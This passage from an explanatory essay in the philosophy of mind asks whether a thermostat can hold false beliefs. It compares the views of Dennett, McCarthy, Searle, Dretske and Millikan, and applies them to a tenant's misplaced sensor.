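| Float and inlet valve | the tank | full | empty | open the valve |
| Speedometer and throttle | the train | fast | slow | open the throttle |

If a float replaces the heat sensor in an electronic thermostat set to 68, and gives the same signals on a scale from 0 to 100, the circuit will open a tank's inlet valve when the tank is 67% full and close it at 69%. When the circuit is on a workbench with nothing attached, there is no temperature or tank level for it to be wrong about.

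The argument works less well for the coil thermostat, because the coil is both the sensor and part of the switch. Nobody can detach it and install a float, so its F has to be "warm". But its A is still undetermined, since the same coil could control an incubator or a greenhouse.

An installed thermostat's states are about the boiler it is wired to. Dennett thought that this link gives them a meaning "of a sort", and conditions under which they are true. But the meaning is minimal, because anyone can change it completely by changing the connections, without altering anything inside the thermostat.

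The connections also don't settle the radiator case. They tie the thermostat to this room rather than the one next door, but A could still be the whole room or only the few inches of air around the coil.

### More senses and more actions

Dennett's more versatile thermostat can see people shivering, hear them complain and buy its own fuel. Each of these additions rules out some of the things the device might be regulating, which makes it harder to reinterpret.

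| Equipment | House temperature | Railway carriage temperature | Oven temperature | Water level in a tank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control circuit alone | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| With a heat sensor | possible | possible | possible | no |
| Also recognises shivering people | possible | possible | no | no |
| Also buys boiler fuel and checks the weather stripping | possible | hardly | no | no |

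Dennett wrote that each sense or action added to a thermostat leaves fewer equally satisfactory interpretations of its internal states, until only one is left in practice, though never in principle. He credited McCarthy with the comparison to a cryptogram, where a longer text allows fewer solutions.

Extra senses also help show that a thermostat beside a radiator can be mistaken about the room. Suppose the versatile thermostat's coil is at 74 beside a radiator, while the room is at 62. At first it believes the room is warm and turns off the boiler. Then it sees people huddled under blankets, hears one of them say that it is freezing, and turns the boiler on again. Its belief has changed although the air at the coil has not, so the first belief was about the room rather than the air at the coil, and it was false because the room was cold.

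A critic could still find a content that was true all along, such as "the coil is warm, nobody is visibly shivering and nobody has complained". But this list grows with every sense we add, while "the room is warm" explains the same behaviour without getting longer. Bennett's unity condition favours the shorter description for much the same reason.

Dennett saw "no magic moment" in the transition from a simple thermostat to a system that really represents the world. He thought that people differ from the thermostat in degree, though very greatly, and that even their beliefs depend partly on where they are. He borrowed the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of a planet exactly like Earth except that what people there call water has a different chemical make-up. Someone moved to that planet would notice nothing, just as nothing in a simple controller registers whether it is regulating temperature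 or the water in a tank.

Searle rejected this route to a mind. He imagined the man from the Chinese room working inside a robot with a television camera and moving limbs. Some of the man's symbols now come from the camera and others move the legs, but he doesn't know that, and he still understands nothing. Searle conceded that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to credit it with intentionality as long as we knew nothing more about it, but we would stop once we knew that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. On this view, a repairer should be among the first to stop talking about a machine's beliefs, because her work is to find out how it operates.

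Dennett and Haugeland answer that people have no more original meaning than their tools do. They claim that whatever stores a remembered shopping list in the brain has exactly the same status as the ink on a written one. Whichever side is right, the same interpretation best predicts what the versatile thermostat will do.

### True, true for a purpose, or a useful fiction

Consider the sentence "It falsely believes the room is warm", spoken of a thermostat beside a radiator in a cold room.

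| Position | Status of the sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Searle | A figure of speech, because thermostats have no beliefs |
| McCarthy | Literally true as a minimal case of belief, if this is the best way to express what someone knows about the thermostat |
| Dretske | The coil misrepresents the room, relative to the job that people gave it |
| Millikan | The reading is wrong, relative to what somebody selected the thermostat for |
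| Dennett, ordinary thermostat | Close to a useful fiction, because "room" and "warm" are the speaker's words |
| Dennett, versatile thermostat | Literally true, as it would be of a person |

A thermostat's function justifies saying that it is wrong, but not that it has beliefs. A car's fuel gauge also has a function and can be wrong, but few people would say that it believes anything. Someone who accepts either functional account needs a further reason to say that a thermostat believes something, such as McCarthy's criteria or the range of behaviour that Dennett's versatile thermostat shows.

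The repairer doesn't need to choose between these positions, because she would move the sensor whether the thermostat is mistaken, as McCarthy could say, or its reading misleads the people who use it, as Searle could say. But she does need to know which place the thermostat is meant to keep warm. In the rented flat, that determines whether she moves the sensor along the hall or into the bedroom.

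The temperature we judge the thermostat against also affects who pays. If the maker promised only that the thermostat would read the air around it to within a degree, a thermometer held beside the coil will show that the maker kept that promise. An installer who promised to control the hall's temperature has broken that promise and should move the thermostat for free. If nobody promised anything about the back bedroom, the tenant or the landlord will have to buy an extra sensor for it.
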